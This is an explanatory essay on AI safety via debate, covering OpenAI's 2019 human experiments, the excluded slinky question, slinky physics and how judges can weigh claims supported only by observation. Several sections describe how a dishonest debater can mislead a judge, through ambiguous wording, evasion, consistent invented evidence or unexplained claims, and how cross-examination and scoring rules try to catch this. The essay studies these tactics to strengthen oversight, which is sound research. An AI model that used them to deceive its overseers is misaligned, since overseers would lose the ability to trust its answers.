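# AI Debate and Claims That Rest on Observation Without an Explanation

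## How AI debate works, and the slinky question that was left out

AI safety via debate is a method for training and supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is better. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018 to address scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check themselves. The debaters narrow their disagreement step by step until what remains is small enough for the judge to settle alone, without mastering the whole subject.

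The method therefore relies on arguments that have steps, and some claims have no such argument behind them. A person can watch a film of an object behaving strangely and be certain that it behaves that way without knowing why. An explanation here means an account of why a claim holds, with steps that an opponent could dispute. An unexplained claim is one that observations support but that its defender has no explanation for. In 2019, a team testing debate with human players ran into such a claim in a question about slinkies (coiled toy springs) and decided to avoid questions of that type.

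### The game and its reward

How people can train an AI system depends on how much of the task they can do or judge themselves. Sometimes a person can demonstrate the task. Sometimes the person cannot perform it but can recognise success on sight, as with a robot doing a backflip, an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system could look for flaws and report them, but its report can be wrong, and so can a criticism of that report. Irving and colleagues take this regress to its limit by having two systems keep criticising each other's statements until the judge has enough information to decide.

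In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

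Debate is meant to shape the answers that the systems learn to give. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. Repeated training should produce opponents who do this.

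All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge starts to favour it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from this one path because each debater has picked the strongest move available.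 Similarly, an amateur who watches one game of Go between two professionals learns who is probably the better player without understanding the individual moves.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes this hope more exact. In this version, a fast program H replaces the human judge. It reads a question q and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Alone, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If Alice may supply a supporting statement x, H can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The answer is then "yes" when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some statement makes H accept. If Bob may then reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, so Alice needs a statement that makes H accept whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating moves. Irving and colleagues show that, when the number of turns may grow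 polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the paper offers the result as an analogy, without promising that real systems will reach that far.

### One recursion, from twenty numbers to five

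Recursion means choosing one disputed step of an argument and making it the subject of the next round. Counting prime numbers shows why this helps a weak judge. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes in a huge range is laborious. In Irving and colleagues' version, a debater who states a total must also state the count for half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which. That half is split again, and so on down to a single number, which takes only about twenty halvings for a range of a million.

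*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 experiments, gives a small example. The dishonest debater, who must defend a worse answer, claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater, who defends the correct answer, objects that there are eight. To account for the extra prime, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater objects that there are four. The next round concerns only this second disagreement, so the debaters set aside the numbers from 11 to 20.

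The dishonest debater now divides the range again and claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10". As the summary in the Alignment Newsletter explains, this wording lets the debater count 5 in whichever part is challenged. The debater can list 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the lower part, or 5 and 7 if challenged on the upper part.

To stop this, Barnes and colleagues allow cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know which line of attack is coming. When asked what "between 5 and 10" means, the dishonest debater says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The two parts of the range now fit together without overlap, but the count for the upper part is wrong. If the debater had included 5 in the upper part, the count of two would have been right, and the honest debater would have attacked the addition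 instead.

The judge only has to choose between two short statements, that two of the numbers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are prime or that only one is. A judge who doesn't know how many primes there are up to 20 can still check these five numbers, find that only 7 is prime, and decide the whole debate on that basis.

The general rules follow the same pattern. In each round, both players support their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's case. A player may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The rules don't specify who chooses that objection, so the team gave the choice to the dishonest side to be cautious.

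### People in place of machines

The debaters in these experiments were human. Irving and colleagues had noted in 2018 that open-ended dialogue systems were still far from human performance. Several of the open questions were also about people, above all whether a human judge is good enough. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) had called for researchers trained in human cognition and experimental design to work on such questions. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions. If the physicist's pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, this will encourage lazy and incorrect answers. If no set of rules lets a layperson get helpful answers from human experts, training a machine with superhuman expertise will probably be difficult too.

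In the second half of 2019, the team studied debates between two people who understood a problem well. One argued honestly, the other argued for a clearly worse answer, and a judge tried to identify the correct answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only limited quotations. It settled on physics partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as a judge of advanced AI would.

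Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, but they report no accuracy figure. They had first planned a more conventional experiment with free-form debates in statements of up to 350 characters, judged by workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They meant to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped this plan when free-form debate proved unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. A high threshold was quicker to test against, and it suited their goal of seeing a clear and systematic advantage for honesty.

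Free-form debate failed because the dishonest debater could evade a question by ignoring it, claiming not to understand it, or asking a new one and taking control of the discussion. Recursion and cross-examination were both meant to fix this by exposing the weak part of a false argument so that the honest debater could attack it.

The research organisation Ought tried a related procedure with human players, and the Alignment Newsletter reported the results in February 2020. One player chose a true or false claim about a film review and broke it into supporting claims with quotations; the other chose quotations to refute them. A new judge ruled on each piece, and a single "invalid" ruling was enough to reject the whole claim. Judges who saw an undivided claim did no better than chance. One level of division brought accuracy to 65% and two levels to 69%, though only after the experimenters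 had used the results to tune their settings. Some of the errors were rejections of true claims that no single quotation clearly supported, because the evidence lay in the tone and style of the whole paragraph. Rohin Shah, who wrote the summary, warned against reading much into the low scores, since film reviews may be unusually ambiguous.

### Six properties of a good question, and the one that slinkies lack

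Barnes and colleagues list what they wanted from a debate question:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well.
3. No simple argument settles it at a stroke.
4. It does not need much formal mathematics.
5. The debaters can answer it because they understand the problem, and not only because they have observed the result.
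6. To anyone who understands the problem, one answer is clearly right.

Most of these serve the experiment. Without the first, nobody could tell whether the debate had helped. The second lets the experimenters see which claims are false and how the parts of an argument fit together. The team chose the fourth because it was fairly sure that debate works for formal mathematics and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning. The sixth came up when the team tried to build dishonest arguments for several promising questions and found a reasonable case for a second answer.

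The fifth is different because it concerns the kind of knowledge a debater has. Two people may both know what a spring will do, one because she can derive it and the other because he has seen it. The first can offer claims about forces and motion for an opponent to challenge, while the second can only report what he saw.

The team ran into this difference when it used a question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies. The write-up does not name the behaviour; a familiar example is that the bottom of a hanging slinky stays in place for a moment after someone lets go of the top. Videos showed the behaviour beyond doubt, but the team lacked an explanation for it. Barnes and colleagues first write that apparently nobody understands why it happens, then say more narrowly that their own debaters and experimenters could not easily find a compelling explanation. They neither expect nor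 require debate to work when a debater's explanation amounts to "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence", and they want to avoid such questions.

The evidence for this limit of scope is one question, about slinkies. Barnes and colleagues do not say how often judges got it wrong, and they offer no proof that a debate about an unexplained observation must fail. The word "expect" is a forecast that an experiment could overturn, while "require" is a decision about what debate must achieve to count as a success. The team did want debate to handle arguments too long or confusing for either debater to find the flaw, so it took those on as its next problem.

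Leaving out the slinky question makes sense as a choice of test material, because if a judge answers it wrongly, the experimenters cannot tell whether the rules of debate failed or the honest debater had nothing to say. The video is also a problem, because judges who can watch it don't need a debate, while those who can't have only one debater's word against the other's. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed.

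The exclusion is harder to accept as a policy for real AI systems. Irving and colleagues offer something like a defence of it when they ask whether systems trained through debate will be weaker than others. One of their replies is that people may not want answers that cannot be explained, since a stronger system that gives such answers may be less trustworthy. The slinky question is an awkward case for that reply, because its answer was trustworthy even though the explanation was missing. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that debate also handles badly, or very inefficiently, the rules of thumb that a model has learned because they worked on its training data, which are a much larger body of knowledge. That too was a judgement from experience with the method, not a measurement.

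More recent experiments with AI debaters do not settle the matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?* claims strong evidence, with caveats, that debate can improve the rewards used in training, but its tests come from code, logic and mathematics, where a debater with the right answer can usually show some working. For the slinky question, the working was missing, though the team's wording allows that someone else might have supplied it. The same question could therefore meet the fifth condition if the debaters knew more mechanics.

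## What counts as evidence without an explanation

A debater who has only watched a film of a falling slinky can still say what another slinky will do. That claim has three parts:

1. a report of what somebody observed: in the film, the lower end stayed still for a moment after someone let go of the top;
2. an assumption that the observed cases are representative: slinkies in general behave like the ones in the film;
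3. an inference from those cases to the case in dispute: this slinky will do the same.

The claim is unexplained when its defender can offer these three parts and no account of why the lower end stays still.

A video can settle for the judge whether the lower end hung motionless while the top dropped towards it, but it does not show which features of the toy mattered. In *Modeling a falling slinky*, Cross and Wheatland (2012) filmed two slinkies chosen to be very different, one metal (215.5 grams, 86 turns) and one plastic (48.7 grams, 39 turns). In both, the lower end waited about a quarter of a second for the collapsing top to reach it. Two such different toys make a better sample than one, but someone with no theory of springs cannot say whether two are enough, or whether weight and number of turns are the right things to vary.

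The inference can fail even when the filmed slinkies are ordinary. Suppose they all hung at rest before the drop, but the disputed question is about a slinky that is bobbing up and down when someone lets go. Its lower end may already be moving, so a rule taken from the films can give the wrong answer.

Barnes gave Filan a machine learning example in which the assumption of representativeness fails. An image classifier learns dog breeds from correctly labelled pictures, but every husky in them stands on snow. Given a picture of a husky on grass, the classifier may not recognise the breed.

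AI researchers make unexplained claims about their own systems too. The Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, contains layers whose standard form computes max(0, xW)W₂ from an input x, where W and W₂ are matrices of learned weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested "gated" layers, which add a third matrix, V. One of them computes (max(0, xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Shazeer narrowed the gated layers so that every version had the same number of weights and needed the same computation. After full training, the error on text the model had not seen was 1.677 with the standard layer and 1.633 with the best gated one. In shorter runs, repeated four times per design, the gap was 0.055, while the spread between runs of the same design was at most 0.010.

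Shazeer wrote, "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work," and credited their success to divine benevolence. Like the slinky film, his tables make it hard to doubt the result, which is that the gated layers did better in his experiments. But those experiments used only one code base and one model size.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) examines whether such improvements carry over to other settings. Three gated designs all beat the standard Transformer on a language-understanding test and a summarisation task. On a question-answering task, one gated design scored slightly higher than the standard model (24.87 against 24.60), but the design in the formula above did clearly worse (21.96). An engineer who had chosen that design for answering questions, based on Shazeer's tables, might have ended up with a weaker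 system.

### Two ways of knowing

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gave a more general account of what debate can verify. They wanted a method that lets people learn anything an AI model knows. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning about what follows from what, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as in recognising patterns or updating a probability as evidence comes in. They wrote that "Debate focuses on verifying things via step-by-step reasoning."

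The hypothesis is about how a model comes to know something, but whether a claim is unexplained depends on what its defender can say to support it. A model may reach an answer through a shortcut it learned from data, and people may be unable to follow that shortcut but able to follow a longer argument for the same answer. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that such arguments exist for a substantial share of what a model knows, and they noted that the argument need not resemble the model's own route to the answer. If the debater can find the argument, the claim is explained, however the model first reached the answer.

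Often the debater will not find an explanation. Barnes and Christiano judged that human experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more questions than they could settle in a reasonable time by writing an argument that a layperson can check at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of experience and a feel for the subject. Barnes and Christiano don't count these questions, but the situation is familiar from everyday cases, such as a good mechanic who knows which part has failed but can't fully explain how he knows.

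### Why the lower end of a slinky waits

Barnes and colleagues did not name the behaviour that puzzled them, so nobody can tell whether physicists had already explained it. Physicists had explained the best-known candidate, the way the lower end of a falling slinky hangs in the air. M. G. Calkin published a model of it in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1993, and Unruh worked out why the lower end stays at rest in *The Falling Slinky* (2011). A year later, Cross and Wheatland built on Calkin's model and called the physical explanation "straightforward". Another candidate is a slinky's ability to walk down stairs, and Cross and Wheatland's references include a 2010 model of it.

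In a hanging slinky, each turn holds up the weight of all the turns below it, so the gaps between turns are widest at the top. For a turn near the bottom, the upward pull of the turns above balances the downward pull of gravity and the turns below. When someone lets go of the top, the uppermost turns lose their support and snap downwards. The turn near the bottom stays where it is, because its neighbours have not moved yet and the forces on it still balance. It starts to fall only when the change in tension has travelled down the spring to it.

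As long as the turns are not touching, the motion follows

m ∂²x/∂t² = k ∂²x/∂ξ² + mg

Here x is how far down a point on the slinky is at time t, and ξ identifies the point by the fraction of the slinky's mass above it. The total mass is m, the stiffness of the spring is k, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The terms on the right are the net pull from the neighbouring turns and the weight. They cancel at every point when the slinky hangs at rest, and after the release they still cancel wherever the disturbance has not reached. The equation describes waves that travel the length of the spring in a time √(m/k).

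The collapsing turns reach the lower end sooner than such a wave would. Unruh compared a realistic slinky, whose coils crash into each other and stick, with an imaginary one whose coils can pass through each other. The lower end of the imaginary slinky stays still for √(m/k). In the realistic one, the collapsed part moves down as a shock front and reaches the lower end after 1/√3 of that time, or about 58%. Calkin's model, as Cross and Wheatland describe it, gives the same fraction for a slinky whose bottom turns don't touch.

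The slinky's centre of mass still falls with the ordinary acceleration g from the moment of release. The top falls faster than a dropped stone would, which makes up for the lower end not falling at all. Calkin found the position of the front by setting the momentum of the moving part equal to mgt, the total momentum that gravity has supplied by time t.

An opponent could dispute any of these steps, so this is the kind of explanation that debate needs. It still depends on data in several places. The equation assumes Hooke's law, which says that the tension in a spring is proportional to its stretch, and Cross and Wheatland take that law as given. That law fails once the turns touch, so they had to treat the collapsed part separately. Calkin had assumed that turns close up instantly, which would give the top of a typical slinky a speed of about 4.5 metres per second at the moment of release.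 In one of Cross and Wheatland's films, the gap between the eighth and tenth turns took about a tenth of a second to close. They let the tension behind the front fall linearly because the spacing in the film shrank in roughly that way. They also chose the value of k that best fitted the films.

Hooke's law can itself be an unexplained claim. Someone stretched some springs, assumed they were representative, and applied the result to a new spring. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that physical constants and laws of physics may have no explanation and be "just what fits the data". If any reliance on data made a claim unexplained, almost nothing outside pure mathematics would count as explained.

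Someone who has only the film relies on a few drops of a slinky to predict another drop, while someone with the explanation relies on a law about springs that many other observations have tested, and can draw further predictions from it. Cross and Wheatland used their fitted values of k to predict how long each slinky would take to bounce up and down once when hung from a support, which nobody could have predicted from the films alone. For the metal slinky they predicted 2.23 seconds and measured 2.18; for the plastic one they predicted 1.88 and measured 1.77. The errors are within what they expected from the limits of their filming.

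Mixed cases like this one are common, so the two ways of knowing overlap. A debate about the slinky could trace the reasoning back to Hooke's law and stop there, because the judge already accepts the law or can look it up. If the judge did not accept it, the debaters would have to report how springs have behaved in the past.

### Four reasons for having no explanation

Sometimes nobody can explain an observed result, as was apparently the case in 2020 with the advantage of Shazeer's gated layers. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still describe the reasons for the advantage as unclear, but they offer a partial explanation. They study a matrix that records, for each pair of training examples, how similarly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The ratio of this matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is its condition number, κ,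 and the number of training steps needed to reach a given error grows roughly in proportion to κ. With n examples and d input dimensions, they find that κ grows like n/d for the standard network and like n/d² for the gated one, so the gated network should learn faster. Their experiments suggest that gating mainly speeds up learning and does little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

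The proof covers two-layer networks with randomly generated inputs. A sceptic can therefore ask whether it carries over to the deep networks in real language models, whereas in 2020 a sceptic could only have asked for more experimental results. Lyu and colleagues report tests with other activation functions and real data that partly answer this question.

In other cases an explanation exists but the debaters don't know it, as with anyone who has seen the slinky film but not the physics. Cross and Wheatland think undergraduates should be able to understand their model, yet the behaviour surprises most people who see it, and one video of it had more than 800,000 views by 2012. Two debaters who had never studied waves could honestly say that they knew of no explanation, even though a physicist could quickly give one. Whether there is "no known explanation" therefore depends on whom one asks,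 and a judge who hears this from a debater learns only that the debater doesn't know of one.

A debater may also have only a learned intuition, a judgement formed from many past examples that the debater can neither list nor turn into reasons. In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater is sure that conservation of energy is more likely to solve a certain physics problem than adding up the forces. It has no argument for this, only the memory that energy has worked better on the problems it has tried. The other debater replies that forces have worked better on the problems it has tried. An intuition like this gives others less to check than the slinky film, which shows particular drops that anyone can watch again. The debater can say only that there were many cases and that most went one way.

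Finally, the observations may be private to one debater. Suppose only one of them saw the slinky fall and nobody filmed it. Barnes and colleagues' theory of cross-examination assumes that the debaters are copies of the same model and that each knows everything the other knows. A private observation breaks that assumption, because the opponent cannot tell whether the report is true, let alone whether the case was typical. This problem can arise with or without an explanation. A debater might have a sound theory of springs and still be the only one who knows how stiff this particular spring is.

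These four situations can overlap, but they call for different remedies. More research may help when nobody has an explanation, and better-informed debaters may help when somebody does. Private observations call for access to the data. Learned intuition is the hardest to deal with because the person who has it has no record to hand over. It is also the most similar to what a neural network acquires in training.

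### Problems that look similar

An ambiguous claim can also be hard for an opponent to attack, but for a different reason. In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, one debater argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean water spills. If it means the ice and the air inside it, an increase in displacement would make water spill, but there is no increase. As with "between 5 and 10" in the debate about primes, the argument fails once the debater has to choose one meaning. Making an unexplained claim more precise doesn't solve the problem. "The lower end will not move for the first fifth of a second" is already very precise, and a debater may still have no idea why it is true.

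Someone can in principle check an unexplained claim about a slinky by dropping the slinky and watching. Value questions differ because people can agree on every observation and still disagree about the answer. Barnes told Filan that such questions are hard to keep out of debate, since a judge who must choose the better answer may have to consider what that choice will lead to. She recalled an American student debating team that argued for its answer partly on the grounds that its winning would make debating more fun and so benefit students. Observation could not settle whether that is a good reason.

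An unexplained claim has no steps between the observations and the conclusion, which makes it different from an argument that is too long for either debater to search for the flaw. But a debater who replaces an unexplained claim with a full argument can end up with one that long. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater who used intuition to reach an answer must either justify the intuition to the judge or lay out the whole argument without it, and that argument may be very long.

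## Why the opponent has so little to attack

Barnes and colleagues did not spell out why they expected debate to fail on questions like the slinky one. Their account of how debate works suggests this argument:

1. Debate favours honesty because the debaters can narrow a dispute to one small step that the judge can check.
2. They can do this only if the argument has steps between its starting point and its conclusion.
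3. An unexplained claim has almost none.
4. The opponent therefore cannot show the judge a flaw, even when the claim is false.
5. The judge has to fall back on weighing the overall credibility of the two sides, which is the task that debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Most of this is right, but "almost no steps" is too strong, because an opponent can question how the observations were gathered. In some disputes, that is enough for the honest side to win.

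### Why another round does not help

The free-form debates of 2019 are evidence that honest debaters need narrowing to win. No rule forced the debaters to narrow anything, and the debates failed. Barnes and colleagues recall that the debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words. Honesty might still win without narrowing, since a true account may fit together better than a false one and a judge may notice evasion. The 2019 debates were between people about physics, so they don't show that narrowing is always necessary, but they do suggest that it is risky to rely on honesty winning without it.

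The rules also let an opponent object to the overall structure of an argument, not just to its individual claims. Barnes and Christiano later added a standing question to each round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. This helps when a debater's statements are all true but misleading in combination. An opponent can therefore always challenge the inference from the observed cases to the case in dispute.

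This challenge does not make the dispute any smaller. In the debate about primes, a false total always meant a false count for some smaller range. But if a debater shows ten films to support the claim that the lower end of every slinky waits, the claim can be false even though all ten films are genuine. The error is then in the assumption that other slinkies behave like the ten in the films, which is almost the same claim the debaters started with. They can argue about it for several more rounds without reaching anything the judge can check.

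### Sampling, measurement and confounding

Scientists regularly dispute each other's evidence without knowing the mechanism behind a result. They ask who chose the cases, how accurate the measurements were, and whether the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result (confounding). An opponent can dispute these same points, so an unexplained claim offers more to attack than it first seems to.

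Measurement is often the easiest of these to settle. If the opponent says the film is too coarse to show a delay at the lower end, the debaters can point to the number of frames. At 30 frames per second, a quarter-second delay spans seven or eight frames, which a judge can count. Debaters can use Shazeer's tables on gated layers in a similar way to answer some objections, such as that the better layers were simply larger or that the gap was due to luck.

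Confounding can even lead to a full recursion. Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, discuss the opinion that children fail at school because their parents take too little interest. One way to support it is to compare children whose parents are highly involved with children whose parents are not. Suppose a dishonest debater has made this comparison and obtained the following (invented) figures:

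| | Involved parents | Uninvolved parents |
|---|---|---|
| Richer families | 4 of 80 children fail | 1 of 20 children fails |
| Poorer families | 5 of 20 children fail | 20 of 80 children fail |
| All families | 9 of 100 children fail | 21 of 100 children fail |

The dishonest debater points to the bottom row, where children with uninvolved parents fail more than twice as often. The opponent replies that most of the involved parents in this sample are richer, and asks to compare only the poorer families. The next round is about whether 5 out of 20 is a lower rate than 20 out of 80. The judge can see that both are a quarter, and that the rate for richer families is 5% in both columns. The dishonest debater loses, even though nobody has explained why children from poorer families fail more often.

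This debate works as well as the one about primes, but it depends on both debaters being able to see data that include each family's income. It also depends on the opponent, who has found a particular difference between the groups and can show what happens without it, and on the judge, who knows enough about families to see why money might matter.

If the data did not include income, the opponent could say only that the involved parents might be richer. An opponent could raise a similar doubt about almost any comparison of this kind, including one that leads to the right conclusion. A dishonest opponent can raise it against a true claim as easily as an honest opponent can raise it against a false one, so the judge learns very little from it.

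Giving the judge background knowledge may be harder than giving them the data. Brem and Rips cite a study of electricity by Schauble and colleagues (1992), in which people without a solid theory of how circuits work could not tell what would make a good experiment. The same is likely to be true of springs. A slinky may behave differently when it is bobbing than when it hangs at rest, but its color will make no difference. A judge who knows no mechanics has little reason to take an objection about motion more seriously than one about color. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who were likely to lack this knowledge. To qualify, people had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Such a judge should be able to follow the table about school failure but could struggle to say which features of a spring matter.

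People very often use an explanation to work out which differences between cases matter. Without one, the opponent can think of many objections but has no good way to choose among them or to show the judge that one is serious.

### When the opponent finds no flaw

The opponent may have observations of its own. A film of a dropped slinky whose lower end moved at once would refute the claim that the lower end always stays still at first. But many claims that people and models learn from experience are about what usually happens, and a single exception does little to weaken those. The opponent also needs a counterexample, or a way to get one by running a new test.

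Claims about what usually happens call for probabilities, which create a problem if the judge simply picks a winner. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim is 98% likely to be true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

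With a logarithmic rule, for example, the dishonest debater outscores the honest one by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true. When the claim is false, the honest debater outscores the dishonest one by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. On average, the honest debater scores higher by 0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02, or roughly 0.09 per claim. This removes the reward for overconfidence, but only if somebody eventually finds out whether the claim was true. If the judge cannot settle an unexplained claim, the judge has no outcome to score the probabilities against.

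The judge must then decide how much weight to give the opponent's failure to find a flaw. In the 2019 version of debate, Barnes and colleagues treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. If a debate ended with no objection still in dispute, they told the judge to assume that there were no other obvious objections worth accepting. This makes sense for a short argument with clear steps, because a capable opponent would probably have found a faulty step. With an unexplained claim, the opponent may have nothing that shows whether it is true, so failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

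The judge must then choose between the two debaters on their general credibility, which Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their judges were to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and to rule against a debater if they found compelling evidence that it had lied or misled. They wrote that weighing the overall strength of each side's arguments "can be a much harder task" than looking for evidence of a lie.

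In daily life, people judge credibility, sometimes well, by looking at qualifications, past performance and whether someone has a motive to mislead. Most of this is unavailable in a debate between two copies of the same AI model, because both have the same training and therefore the same qualifications and track record. The judge can use that record to estimate how often the model is right in general, but not to decide which copy is right this time. The copies may differ in how confident or fluent they sound, but a dishonest debater can learn to sound confident too.

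### What cross-examination can catch

Cross-examination seems like a remedy because it lets a debater ask for details the other side left out. Under the 2019 rules, the questioner can put the same question to perhaps ten earlier copies of the opponent and choose which answer to show the judge. The copies cannot communicate, and each question or answer is limited to 200 characters.

Barnes and colleagues expected this to leave a dishonest debater with two bad options. If its copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If they agree, it is committed to a definite argument, and the honest debater can attack the part that is wrong. In the complexity-theory model, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In the proof, the debaters end up disagreeing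 about a single step of a computation, and the judge only has to check that step.

Cross-examination can make a debater state how far an unexplained claim extends. A debater who says that "slinkies" wait could mean all slinkies or only those that hang at rest. If the disputed slinky is bobbing up and down, the narrower claim doesn't cover it, and the broader claim needs evidence from slinkies that were moving when someone let go. Cross-examination can also expose made-up observations. If the debater never saw a film and is inventing details as it goes, ten copies of the debater may disagree about whether the slinky was metal or plastic.

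A consistent false generalisation is much harder to catch. Suppose a debater has seen ten real drops, describes them all accurately and draws the wrong conclusion about the next one. Every copy of the debater will give the same true answers about what it saw, so the opponent has no contradiction to show the judge. The commitment does not help either, because the testimony is true and the mistake is about cases that nobody has observed. A debater that invented its evidence can be just as consistent if it settled the details before the debate.

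The procedure may even hurt an honest debater that has only a learned intuition. If the opponent asks how many past problems the intuition comes from, the debater has no list to consult, and its copies may give different numbers. If each copy has a 5% chance of giving an answer that sounds wrong, an opponent who asks ten copies has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one such answer to show the judge. The judge would then have to tell this ordinary vagueness apart from lying.

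### Accepting or rejecting every unexplained claim

Suppose one debater makes an unexplained claim, the other denies it, and nothing in the debate helps the judge tell whether it is true. The judge could follow a fixed rule, either always accepting such claims or always rejecting them. Let q be the share of these disputes in which the honest debater makes the claim. Always accepting is then right in a share q of the disputes, and always rejecting is right in a share 1 − q. If q is 0.5, neither rule does better than a coin flip.

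If the judge knows that q is far from 0.5, one of the rules does better than chance. When q is 0.7, for example, accepting every unexplained claim gives the right result 70% of the time. But q can change during training, because it depends on what the debaters choose to say, and they learn what wins.

If a judge always accepts claims that rest on unexplained observations, a dishonest debater no longer needs an argument with steps that an opponent could attack. It can say that its data support the answer and that it does not know why. Suppose such claims were at first made in 100 debates, 70 of them by the honest side, so that always accepting them was right 70% of the time. If dishonest debaters then make such claims in another 60 debates, the honest side makes only 70 of the 160 claims, and the rule is right 44% of the time.

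Always rejecting unexplained claims has the opposite effect. Suppose the honest side makes an unexplained claim in 30 of 100 disputes and the dishonest side does so in the other 70, so rejection is right 70% of the time. Dishonest debaters find that unexplained claims lose, and in 50 of their 70 disputes they make up an explanation instead. Of the 50 unexplained claims that remain, 30 come from honest debaters who have only observations to offer, so rejection is now right only 40% of the time. The honest debaters are also under pressure to either give up a true answer or dishonestly invent an explanation.

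To do better, a judge must be more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. If the judge accepts true unexplained claims with probability a and false ones with probability b, the share of correct decisions is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

and when q is 0.5 this equals 0.5 + (a − b)/2. Always accepting means that a and b are both 1, and always rejecting means that both are 0, so the gap between them is zero either way. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones is right 60% of the time. To reach the 90% that Barnes and colleagues aimed for, the judge would need a gap of 0.8, for example by accepting 90% of true claims and only 10% of false ones.

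The gap also matters for training. A debater that makes an unexplained claim wins with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. If a and b are equal, the debater has no reason to prefer the true claim. Questions about sampling and confounding help to the extent that they widen the gap, as they did with the figures for school failure. A judge could therefore ask for the data and the collection method without requiring an explanation, though this will not help much when the judge cannot tell which flaws matter.

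### How people weigh a mechanism against data

So far, the judge has had no preference between an explanation and an observation, but human judges often do. In *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution*, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) asked people what they would want to know to identify the cause of an event. Participants tended to ask more about possible mechanisms than about covariation, which is whether a factor and an event occur together. Someone trying to explain a car crash might ask whether the driver was drunk before asking how often other drivers crash on that road.

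People can reasonably want a mechanism without accepting every story that supplies one. Brem and Rips tested whether people confuse genuine evidence, such as a comparison between groups, with "pseudoevidence", a plausible account of how a cause could have its effect with nothing to show that it does. In one experiment, 24 students saw one piece of support for an opinion on each of 16 social issues, such as why teachers become apathetic, and rated how strong the support was. On a seven-point scale, the causal stories averaged 4.13 and the genuine evidence 3.86.

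That difference was only marginally significant, and most of it came from very low ratings for arguments that merely ruled out other causes. Without those arguments, the averages were 4.13 and 4.04. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer stories. The more worrying result is that they rated stories with no data behind them about as highly as actual data.

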